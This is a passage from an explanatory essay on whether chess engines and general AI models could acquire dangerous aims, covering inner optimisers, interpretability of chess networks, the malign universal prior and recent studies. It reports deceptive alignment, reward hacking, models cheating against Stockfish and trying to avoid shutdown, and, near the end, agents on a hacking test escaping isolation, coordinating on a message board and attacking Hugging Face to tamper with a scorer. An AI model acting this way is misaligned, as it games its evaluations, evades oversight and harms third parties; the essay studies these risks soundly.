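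The harm from the memory habit would depend on what else the computer was running. It might close a web browser on a laptop, but on a hospital server it might close the program that monitors patients, which could be fatal. Any badly written program that used too much memory could cause the same problem. With training, though, the fault could become a regular habit, and a partial fix could lead to a new version of it, as happened with Ofria's organisms.

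### A software fault or a warning about proofs

The commenter who had pointed to the lack of incidents thought the memory story supported a different view, that an hour spent reading the source code would be as useful as five hours of philosophy. Programmers rely on abstractions, simplified descriptions such as "AlphaZero chooses chess moves" that let them ignore the layers underneath. An abstraction leaks when one of those layers affects the result anyway. The memory story depends on exactly how the search stores positions and how the operating system responds to a memory shortage, and words such as "intelligent" and "goal-directed" don't describe those details. The commenter suggested that the most useful thing safety researchers could produce might be a checklist of faults to look for.

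The commenter also thought a programmer could fix the fault by ordinary means, either by capping the program's memory or by changing how the network controls the tree. In the commenter's view, a programmer who had thought about memory would have a good chance of preventing the problem without any theorem about rational agents, and knowing the theorem would probably not make a programmer think of memory.

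This is right about the memory habit. If the operating system enforces a memory cap on the chess program alone, other programs are safe from the habit whatever the network learns, because the network has no action that could remove the cap.

But somebody has to think of the cap, and a proof of safety may not help them do so. The same commenter noted that formally verifying a program's source code reveals nothing about memory management if a lower layer handles it. Proofs in cryptography often fail for this reason. For example, a valid proof that a cipher is mathematically secure may not cover the time a computer takes to run it, which can give away the key.

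One participant therefore worried that Shah's post would lead people to regard powerful processes as safe because they did not look like a dangerous kind of process. The participant thought that Shah's argument relied on leaky abstractions too. The reply was that the argument Shah was criticising relied on them just as much, and that a mistaken inference from a leaky abstraction could also lead people to rule out a safe design.

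Both complaints are fair, but they matter less for chess than for most other tasks. A chess program needs very little from its computer, so its developers can list the few main side channels and restrict each one, though they may miss some. They can cap the program's memory and processor time, cut off its network access and store the record of results somewhere it cannot write.

Such a list is much harder to make for a program that works in the physical world. The discussion under Shah's post mentioned a classic example, a machine that tries to maximise the number of diamonds in the universe. A chess programmer can write down a complete imaginary world and confine the search to it. Nobody can do that for the diamond machine, because it would have to learn what the world is like, and what it learned could include the computer it runs on.

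## 2019 onwards: whether training could produce a planner with its own aims

Training might build a planner inside the neural network, with an objective that nobody chose. This worry is separate from the memory habit proposed for AlphaZero, which does not involve a planner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, worked out when this might happen and how it could go wrong. Researchers have since examined the insides of chess networks and found that they do look ahead, but only at moves on the board.

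### What an inner optimiser is

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone do not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for network weights that reduce the loss. The network it produces usually isn't one. An image classifier, for example, generally applies what training has built into it, without searching among options. But a network could also learn to predict the results of several plans and pick the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), and a plainer name is inner optimiser. The inner optimiser is the network itself running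 this search, not a second agent inside it.

An inner optimiser has its own objective, which may differ from the one the developers wrote down. Suppose developers train an agent to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will get the same score in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent that seeks red things will still navigate skilfully, but it will go to the furniture instead of the door.

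Wiener's war machine did harm because people had given it a bad score, but an inner optimiser could pursue the wrong goal even if the score were exactly right, as the score in chess is.

Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about what they called deceptive alignment. A capable inner optimiser might learn what its training rewards and score well only as a means to a different objective. It could then behave differently after training. They wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous inner optimisers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

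### When training would favour an inner search

Training can build good habits into a network, or it can build a network that works out what to do in each new situation. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a toy model. An environment contains $N$ situations, each needing a different response. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining options. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself uses up $f(x)$ of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over all the situations. Each situation then receives

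$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and each bit of inner search uses 50 of them. The table compares a network that relies on habits with one that does 20 bits of inner search.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation, habits only | Bits per situation, inner search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, habits work better than search when a system faces few situations, but search works better when it faces many. They admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it explains why they expect more varied situations to favour inner optimisers, and why they suggest restricting AI systems to narrow tasks as a possible safeguard.

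A network can play tic-tac-toe perfectly without searching ahead, because a few simple rules are enough. Chess has far too many positions for that. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without an outside search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. AlphaZero has a hand-written search, so its network has less need to learn one. But training pushes the network to predict which moves that search will prefer, and a network that could look a few moves ahead would predict them better.

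Several other conditions affect how likely training is to produce an inner search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to find good moves in a huge number of positions. But training changes the weights gradually, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve play. A network that can store intermediate results has more time to search, while a limit on running time favours habits. A task that involves predicting people may also favour an inner optimiser, because people plan, and the network could reuse its machinery for predicting plans to make them.

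AlphaZero's network does the same number of calculations for every position and stores nothing between moves. Its task also does not involve predicting people. The network is therefore likely to learn a short inner search over moves, but unlikely to learn a long one.

### What aims a chess network could acquire

An inner search over moves could easily have a slightly wrong objective, as in the red doors example. In most training games, the side with more pieces wins, so a network might learn to search for ways to win pieces instead of the game. It would play well until it reached a position where the only winning move gave up its queen, and then it would lose the game.

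An aim about the outside world would be much harder to acquire. Suppose part of the network came to represent whether the computer's power supply was secure. AlphaZero's input covers only the game, so that part could never receive information about the power supply. It could not improve the network's predictions either, so training would not favour it, and the penalty on large weights in AlphaZero's loss would tend to shrink its weights.

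Deceptive alignment would require the network to distinguish training from use. AlphaZero chooses moves partly at random during training, so the recent positions in its input could show odd moves. A network could in principle learn to recognise these games by such moves. But it would only have learned to tell two styles of chess apart, and nothing would connect either style to people who might change its weights.

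A powerful enough reasoner might look at a chessboard and guess that somebody had invented the game. But AlphaZero's training would not reward that guess, because it would not change which moves the network chose.

### What researchers found inside AlphaZero and Leela

Familiar concepts, such as king safety, are the easiest things to look for in a chess network. Researchers look for a concept with a probe, a small model trained to predict it from the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to read.

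McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players did not have. They kept those they could teach to another AI system, then made puzzles from them to test whether four of the world's top grandmasters could learn them.

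A network can represent king safety without planning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planning in the network from Leela Chess Zero with its tree search turned off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and on its own reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see where on the board it stores information.

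Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network could solve but a weaker one could not. They numbered the moves in each solution, so the opponent's reply is move 2 and the player's next move is move 3. If the network looks ahead, it should work out move 3 before choosing move 1. They tested this in several ways:

- They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. This is called activation patching. Doing it in layer 10 for the square where move 3 lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 50% to 37%.
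- They found a component in layer 12 that often passes information from the square where move 3 lands to the square where move 1 lands. They set this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar connections in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.
- They trained a probe to predict move 3. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

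The patching results show that the network uses the information about move 3, which a probe alone could not do. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network considers alternative lines of play. In a study using 609 puzzles, he disrupted the squares involved in one line, and the network often switched to the other. He also found traces of look-ahead as far as move 7, although his probes were much less accurate at that distance.

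Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and traced how these features affect each move's probability. The network processed candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, it gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than a checkmate in one move (28.8%). They traced this mistake to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations around one pawn. The features they list are all about chess, such as the location of a knight, a possible queen exchange or a high chance of winning.

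*Maia*, another chess network, has an adjustable skill setting and also plays without search. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the layers that matter most for finding knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, lie deeper in the network at higher settings. In this case, greater skill meant more processing of the same chess pattern.

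### When look-ahead does not decide the move

We would expect a planner with a single aim to play the best move its look-ahead has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network often doesn't. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not.

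Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests used by Jenner and colleagues and found that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The later layers had shifted towards safer-looking moves, and 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. When they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

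Leela's network also estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The network looks more like a mixture of look-ahead and habits than a planner with one consistent aim.

The mistakes don't come from a badly written objective. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. It seems to have learned a preference for safe play that works in ordinary games and fails in unusual ones. The network therefore learned something different from what its training rewards, but the consequence is a missed win.

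The clearest case of an inner optimiser comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found signs that a network trained on the game was searching for plans, although nobody had built search into it. Unlike Leela's network, this one stores information from one move to the next.

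In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the network's algorithm. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board, and 59 of them hold planned paths. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts back those that hit a wall. The strongest path suppresses the others. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing what the other 37 had stored.

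Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that inner optimisers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described exist. They also found a mismatch with the training objective. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the network's internal values do not measure path length. The network usually takes the shorter route because a short path connects a box to its target sooner. They exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

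There is a good case, though open to dispute, that the path channels amount to an explicitly represented objective. Training can produce a planner whose aim differs slightly from the one its developers wrote. The aim is still about pushing boxes, which is all the network has information about.

### What these methods could miss

A probe finds only the kind of thing its designer looks for, so a probe trained to detect king safety will not reveal an unrelated aim. Similarly, the search for new concepts in AlphaZero covered only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the activations.

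A probe can also pick up information that accompanies a decision without causing it. In Sokoban, researchers redirected the player 21% of the time by changing the activations that an earlier probe had identified, and 53% of the time by changing the agent-movement channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had found. Patching, by contrast, can miss information spread across many parts of a network. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network used them.

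Even the detailed Sokoban study left 21 of the 96 channels unexplained. Studies of Leela rely on selected puzzles, so they could miss something that happens only in rare positions. Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness against ring attacks by training a program to beat it, not by examining its network.

These methods therefore can't prove that a chess network has no hidden aim. Its inputs and outputs are better evidence, because anyone can check them in the code and they would also limit any plan in the unexplained part of the network.

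### The universal prior: a search over all programs

This reassurance depends on how the program was made. A search over all possible programs might find one that already contained a lot of information about things other than the game. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of this danger in an argument about the universal prior.

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is an idealised method of prediction. It gives every possible program a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits, so a program 10 bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. It discards programs whose output conflicts with the data so far. The remaining programs predict what comes next, and each prediction counts in proportion to the program's weight.

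Christiano's argument, which Mark Xu later set out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, is that programs containing intelligent beings might come to dominate these predictions. It goes roughly like this:

1. A very short program can generate an entire universe. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has a few simple rules for turning squares on and off, and they can produce very complex patterns.
2. Some of these universes run for long enough that intelligent beings develop in them.
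3. The beings realise that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make decisions, and that part of their own universe serves as their program's output.
4. They use that part to write correct predictions of the other person's data, which keeps their program in the running.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they write whatever will lead to the decision they want.

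The argument works only if the beings' program has at least as much weight as an honest one. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose someone wants to predict the images from a camera. An honest program might use 300 bits to describe the laws of physics and 200 to locate the camera in the universe, for a total of 500. The beings' program might also use 300 bits for its physics, and 50 to specify which part of its universe to read. The beings must also pick this camera from all the things they could try to predict. If that choice adds the equivalent of 100 bits, the total is 450, and their program has $2^{50}$ times as much weight as the honest one. If it adds 200 bits, the total is 550, and the honest program has $2^{50}$ times as much weight as theirs.

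Christiano later called his original post "pretty unclear". In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he retold the argument as a story in which our civilisation spreads through the universe and comes to believe it exists inside somebody's thoughts about the universal prior.

The most obvious objection is that nobody can use the universal prior. No algorithm can compute it exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce an output. Even a search limited to short programs would have too many to try, and some would have to simulate a universe for billions of years.

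The beings face a similar difficulty. They live inside a computable program, so they cannot compute the universal prior either, yet they must understand it well enough to manipulate someone who can. The post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the argument makes sense. A reply points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so understanding the prior may take far less computing power than running it. This is plausible, since a beginner can predict, without examining millions of positions, that Stockfish will take an undefended queen. But it doesn't show that the beings could predict a particular camera's images accurately enough.

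Another objection is that the beings would not know which part of their universe served as the output, and might do no better than chance at guessing it. The reply in that discussion was that they could always guess at random, so they should do at least as well as chance, and probably much better.

Applied to chess, the argument implies that an unlimited search for a short program that plays well might find one that simulates a civilisation. Its inhabitants could affect us only through chess moves, so they would have little influence unless somebody used the program for something more important. AlphaZero's training could not produce such a program, because its network does a fixed and fairly small amount of arithmetic on each position, far too little to simulate a universe.

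### How much structure guides the search

An online discussion of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, addressed the large gap between AlphaZero's training and a search over all programs. MuZero's search uses a learned model of how a game works instead of the game's rules. One participant argued that the risk depends on how much freedom the optimiser has to depart from what its designers intended. On this view, MuZero can discover superhuman ways to play, but the structure of the game guides it, so it will not become a general superintelligence that wants to make paperclips.

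The participant contrasted MuZero with a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine with enough computing power to search all possible programs. Nothing guides this search, so it could find an extremely strange solution. Without unlimited computing power, it would almost certainly find nothing. The participant considered MuZero much closer to ordinary training on examples than to the hypercomputer.

Guidance matters because it can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. If a task requires 30 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, a search that learns only whether the whole sequence worked may have to try $10^{30}$ sequences. With a score after every choice, it needs at most 300 attempts. But a search guided this way will never find a strange solution whose early steps score badly.

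The other participant agreed about both extremes but argued that an optimiser can fall between them, with enough structure to succeed and enough freedom to surprise its designers. Nobody can tell from MuZero's source code which chess strategies it will learn. Nor could anyone have predicted from the structure of the human brain that a civilisation of humans would invent nuclear weapons.

MuZero's surprises are all chess moves, so they show only that people cannot predict how it will win. Human civilisation is a better example of the danger, but humans learned in an open-ended world that contained uranium. The evolved programs that deleted a test's answer files are another case of the middle ground.

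The first participant accepted that a middle ground exists, and said that methods like MuZero's would be more worrying in a general, open-ended environment. To use them safely, people would need to understand the scope of the optimisation, which is the board when MuZero plays chess, even if they could not predict the strategies it would find.

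## 2023 to 2026: general models that play games

A large language model can also play chess, and its knowledge and possible outputs extend far beyond the game. Since 2023, people have argued online about whether training such a model intensively to win would be more dangerous than doing the same to a chess engine. Researchers have meanwhile tested how well general models play and how narrow training affects them.

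### A general model under pressure never to lose

One of these discussions followed a 2023 post arguing that an AI able to carry out long, difficult tasks will also behave as if it wants things. "Wanting" an outcome here means only that the system's behaviour keeps turning back towards it, whatever gets in the way.

A critic replied that chess programs plan far ahead without wanting to win even in this sense. A chess program does nothing to stop you if you flip the board over, swap the pieces halfway through or refuse to make its moves for it. The critic argued that either long-term planning is possible without wanting, or chess programs count as wanting to win and we can't use wanting to predict anything about how a system will behave in the real world.

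Another participant answered that a chess program's training limits what it can know and value. It is unclear whether any achievable amount of training would teach it about its own situation, because that knowledge would not improve its moves. Its goal of winning applies only within chess. The participant then imagined a powerful model that was trained on all of humanity's data, could output anything, and was under extreme pressure never to lose at chess. That model could avoid losing by acting on the outside world, and the participant thought it probably would.

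Someone objected that this would only produce an ordinary language model that was also very good at chess. They argued that it would do something stranger, such as threatening its opponents, only if its developers deliberately rewarded it for doing so.

Another reply was that the model would refuse to play, because it can't lose a game it doesn't play. If its only goal were to avoid losing, it would turn down a billion dollars to play one game. The reply mentioned a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy that chose button presses for old video games. When the program was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. It was simple and had no knowledge of the world, but it could press the pause button.

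The participant who proposed the example accepted that it was poorly specified and that a refusal would not be surprising. They meant that a reward for the final result leaves the method open. Moderate training might improve the model's chess, but playing better is not the most reliable way to avoid losing, so much stronger optimisation would lead the model to another method. The participant also thought developers could fairly easily avoid the problem by training a model differently.

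Which of these predictions is right depends on exactly what the developers reward. Suppose a model wins 50% of its games, draws 40% and loses 10% when it plays fairly, but gets a win 90% of the time and a loss 10% when it tampers with the result. The table gives its average score under different rules.

| Scoring rule | Playing | Refusing | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a loss | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
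| +1 for a win | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or refusal | 0.4 | −1 | 0.8 |
| The same, but checks turn 80% of tampering attempts into losses | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |

Refusing is the best choice under the first rule, and tampering is the best choice under the next two. Playing is best only under the last rule, where somebody checks how the model won.

A high score for tampering has no effect on training unless the model sometimes tampers. If it tries to in one game out of 100,000, a million training games will contain about ten attempts. Training will reinforce the successful ones, which makes further attempts more likely. A chess engine will never try, however many games it plays. A general model that can run commands has some chance of trying from the start, because its training text describes people cheating at games and altering files. Training it to behave well may make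 that chance very small.

### What MIRI uses chess to show

The post *Chess bots do not have goals* responds to *The Problem*, a 2025 essay in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that AI could cause human extinction. The post calls it odd to describe a chess program as trying to win. The program receives no reward for winning once training ends. It does not look for more games to win, and if its opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims victory nor makes an illegal move of its own.

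The author accepts that the program optimises for winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves. But many utility functions would recommend the same moves, and only a few of them would also recommend trying to win by acting in the real world. The author sees nothing in training that would favour those few, since any part of the network that considered the real world would waste computation that could be used to consider chess moves.

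This author also attributed the claim about chess programs to Yudkowsky and many others, but was not sure whether there was any evidence for it. The MIRI employee, who had worked on *The Problem*, had never heard anyone make the claim. The employee guessed that anyone who did would be stretching the term "chess bot" to cover something like ChatGPT, which can play chess, although training a chess program that way would not be sensible.

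The difference between general models and narrow game engines may explain much of the confusion. The claim that a chess bot would become dangerous under enough optimisation is a reasonable worry about a general model trained to win at chess by any means, but it does not describe a narrow engine like Stockfish well.

*The Problem* supports the employee's account. MIRI uses board games to argue that AI will not stop at the human level. Go programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best players. MIRI also cites Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour, because it does not go easy on opponents out of mercy and changes its plans at once when they are blocked. But MIRI adds that being goal-oriented is not enough to make a system a superintelligence, since Stockfish is not one.

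The danger MIRI describes comes from a system that is as persistent as Stockfish but has general abilities and acts in the real world. Such a system would treat people who interfered with it as obstacles and have a reason to avoid being switched off, much as Omohundro argued.

MIRI's example of Stockfish is easy to misunderstand, though. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome. Stockfish barely meets this definition, because it changes only the position on a board. MIRI writes that nothing the other player does can make Stockfish drop its goal. This is true of the player's moves, but the player can also close the program, and Stockfish will not resist.

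The employee said the chess example answers two common objections, that AI will never be better than people at thinking tasks and that it will never pursue a goal reliably over a long period. Chess programs disprove the first, and also the second if many moves count as a long period. The employee added that if AI can be superhuman at a game with some number of variables, it could plausibly become superhuman at one with a hundred times as many, or even $10^{80}$.

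That last step is much less secure. Stockfish has the exact rules of chess and can use them to test tens of millions of positions per second before making a move. Nobody has comparable rules for running a company or winning an election. An AI would have to learn how companies and elections work from limited evidence, and a mistaken prediction could be harmful. Superhuman skill in these areas may still be possible, and the employee claimed only that it seemed possible in principle.

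Part of the disagreement was about the word "goal". The author thought a system has a goal if a simple description predicts what it does. "Trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves very well, but it also predicts many actions off the board that the program never takes. The employee preferred to ask how coherently a system pursues its objective, whatever the objective covers. Both thought that chess programs are safe, but they disagreed about why.

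### Few outputs or narrow training

The employee said that chess programs pursue goals but are safe because their action space is very small. If a system has few possible outputs, people can generate them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous. AlphaZero has 4,672 move codes, which a person could check in about 13 hours at ten seconds each.

It is impossible to check every possible output of a general model one by one. A computer that checked a billion replies per second would need about $3\times10^{33}$ years to check the $10^{50}$ possible replies that are just ten word-pieces long. People might be able to check whole categories of output together, but the employee said nobody can yet do this for everything a powerful system might output.

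The number of outputs is an imperfect measure of a system's danger. A system with only two outputs would be extremely dangerous if one of them launched a nuclear missile, as in Wiener's example. Checking single outputs also reveals little about sequences of them. A player who chooses among 35 legal moves 40 times has more than $10^{60}$ possible sequences, far too many to check. Chess moves are safe because the software that receives them only updates the board, so any sequence of moves produces only a game of chess. A list of moves also leaves out side channels, such as the memory a search uses.

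After considering the employee's argument, the author decided that the right criterion was how narrow the training was, not the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess might become good at it, but the author thought it would not develop a desire to win, either in its actions or in how it described itself, because the training would not reward one. At most, it might acquire some search routines useful for other tasks.

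Another participant emphasised what each system had the chance to learn. AlphaGo's network had about 8.2 million weights by one estimate, and whatever it represented was about the Go board and possible moves. It learned almost nothing about its opponents. GPT-4o learned from huge amounts of text and also learned to flatter its users, who responded by approving of its answers.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a general model that developers train only on a game. If the author is right, the training should add skill at the game and perhaps some search ability, but no new aims. If the employee is right, the model is as hard to check as before, because training it on chess does not remove its other possible outputs, such as threatening letters or computer programs.

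### What narrow training does to a general model

There is some evidence that practice at games can improve a language model's other abilities. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained language models through self-play on simple text games. They trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, only on Kuhn poker, a form of poker with three cards. Its results on mathematics and general reasoning tests improved by more than 8%, although the training contained no mathematics problems.

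Liu and colleagues attribute this to habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating the expected value of a choice. A language model can write out these steps in words whether it is playing poker or solving an equation. AlphaZero's networks, which are separate for each game, have no common format like this.

The gain contradicts the idea that training on a game can affect only how a model plays that game. It does not mean that Kuhn poker is a route to general intelligence. The model had already learned a great deal of mathematics from text before it played a hand, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to use this knowledge and set out an answer properly, rather than from any new ability.

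*Chess bots do not have goals* allowed for some transfer of skill. A more serious challenge to its argument comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which found that narrow training can also change how a model behaves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw and no warning.

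On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the view that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. None of the training examples rewarded hostile remarks about humanity.

Betley and colleagues also changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. A model fine-tuned on these examples did not become hostile, although the code had the same flaws, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. One plausible explanation is that the hostile model had already learned from its original training text what malicious people write, and the easiest way to fit the examples without a legitimate reason was to become more like those people in general.

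If this explanation is right, ordinary chess training should not have the same effect, because good chess moves are not malicious. Training a model to win by any available means might have it, however. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of exploiting a flawed grading method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple code.

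The models went on to exploit flaws in other tasks. For example, when they could choose a grader for their work, they tended to choose one who knew less. One of the models, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects and sometimes tried to avoid being shut down. The tests were artificial, and much of the evidence is what the models wrote in reply to questions, so the results don't show how often a model would act this way in ordinary use.

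The author's rule, that training produces only what it rewards, therefore fits AlphaZero much better than it fits a language model. AlphaZero starts with random weights, so it has no existing ideas about malicious people or cheating that chess training could bring out. In a language model, training on a narrow set of examples can strengthen tendencies the model learned from a much broader set.

These results also mean that developers should care about how a general model wins during training. Two models might both win 90% of their practice games, one by finding good moves and the other by exploiting a fault in the software that records the results. A table of wins would not distinguish them, but the second might be much more likely to cheat at other tasks.

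### Weak players with other ways to win

General models have been surprisingly bad at chess. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 of them, first against an opponent that played random legal moves. On each turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves or make a move. It lost if it made three invalid attempts in a row or used up ten rounds of conversation without moving.

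Most models could not reliably beat the random player. The table shows average results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. It also shows results for two individual models. Each model played 30 games.

| Model | Won by checkmate | Drew | Lost by failing to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, average | 45.4% | 30.2% | 24.4% |
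| Other models, average | 0.7% | 24.6% | 71.9% |
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 90% | 0% |

The models lost many games mainly because they failed to use the three permitted actions correctly, but they also made bad chess moves. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, a model without special training in reasoning, blundered on 31.3% of its turns, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, blundered on 4.2% at medium effort.

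Kolasani and colleagues then had the best models play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The strongest model they rated, o3 at low effort, reached an Elo rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there. By the Elo formula, it would score about 51% against the engine's fifth level, rated 750, and about 3% against the tenth, rated 1,375.

General models have improved greatly since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so these figures may understate what such models can do at chess. They show that a model can be useful for programming and mathematics and still play chess no better than a casual player. A specialised engine from the 1990s would have beaten every model in the test.

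Being weak at chess does not make a general model less dangerous, and may increase its incentive to cheat. Stockfish exceeds the human record rating by 800 points, which puts it at about 3,680. A player rated 758 would have about one chance in 20 million of beating it. This figure is rough because the two ratings come from different groups of players, but the chance is clearly tiny. A method of tampering that worked one time in a hundred would be about 200,000 times as likely to succeed.

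Fortune (2025) reported on a study by Palisade Research in which some general models often cheated when instructed to beat Stockfish. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A stronger player has less to gain from cheating. If a model already wins 90% of its games fairly, cheating can raise its win rate by at most 10 percentage points.

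The models in *LLM Chess* could not win by tampering with the game, because the software ignored anything except three permitted actions. Connecting a general model to a game this way gives it an action space close to AlphaZero's, even though it has learned far more about the world. If developers let the same model run commands on the computer that hosts the game, they remove that protection and give it many more ways to win without making it any better at chess.

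### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious case of specification gaming occurred in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI that were supposed to be taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI.

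The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a particular vulnerability, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that it described as highly persistent.

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the vulnerability did not let anyone break in. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to communicate and set up a message board. About 1,200 of them used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs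 ended the next day.

According to METR, the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, which led to the attack.

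As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put this check in place. If so, the agents attacked another company to get around a check that didn't exist, and could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

An agent given an impossible task is in much the same position as a chess program facing a perfect opponent, because the agent cannot pass by doing the task as intended. Unlike a chess program, the ExploitGym agents could write and run code, and they knew enough about computers and testing to look for another way to pass.

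Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the others, so maximising individual scores doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Many of these agents may have had little to lose, since they thought the scorer would disqualify them for having already seen the flag. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

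The number of agents probably mattered as well. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever set up a message board like this. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

Once a board exists, other agents only need to find it. The arguments about chess programs mostly concern how much search or training one system receives. With general agents, running more copies can also make a rare behaviour likely to occur, and the copies can help each other.

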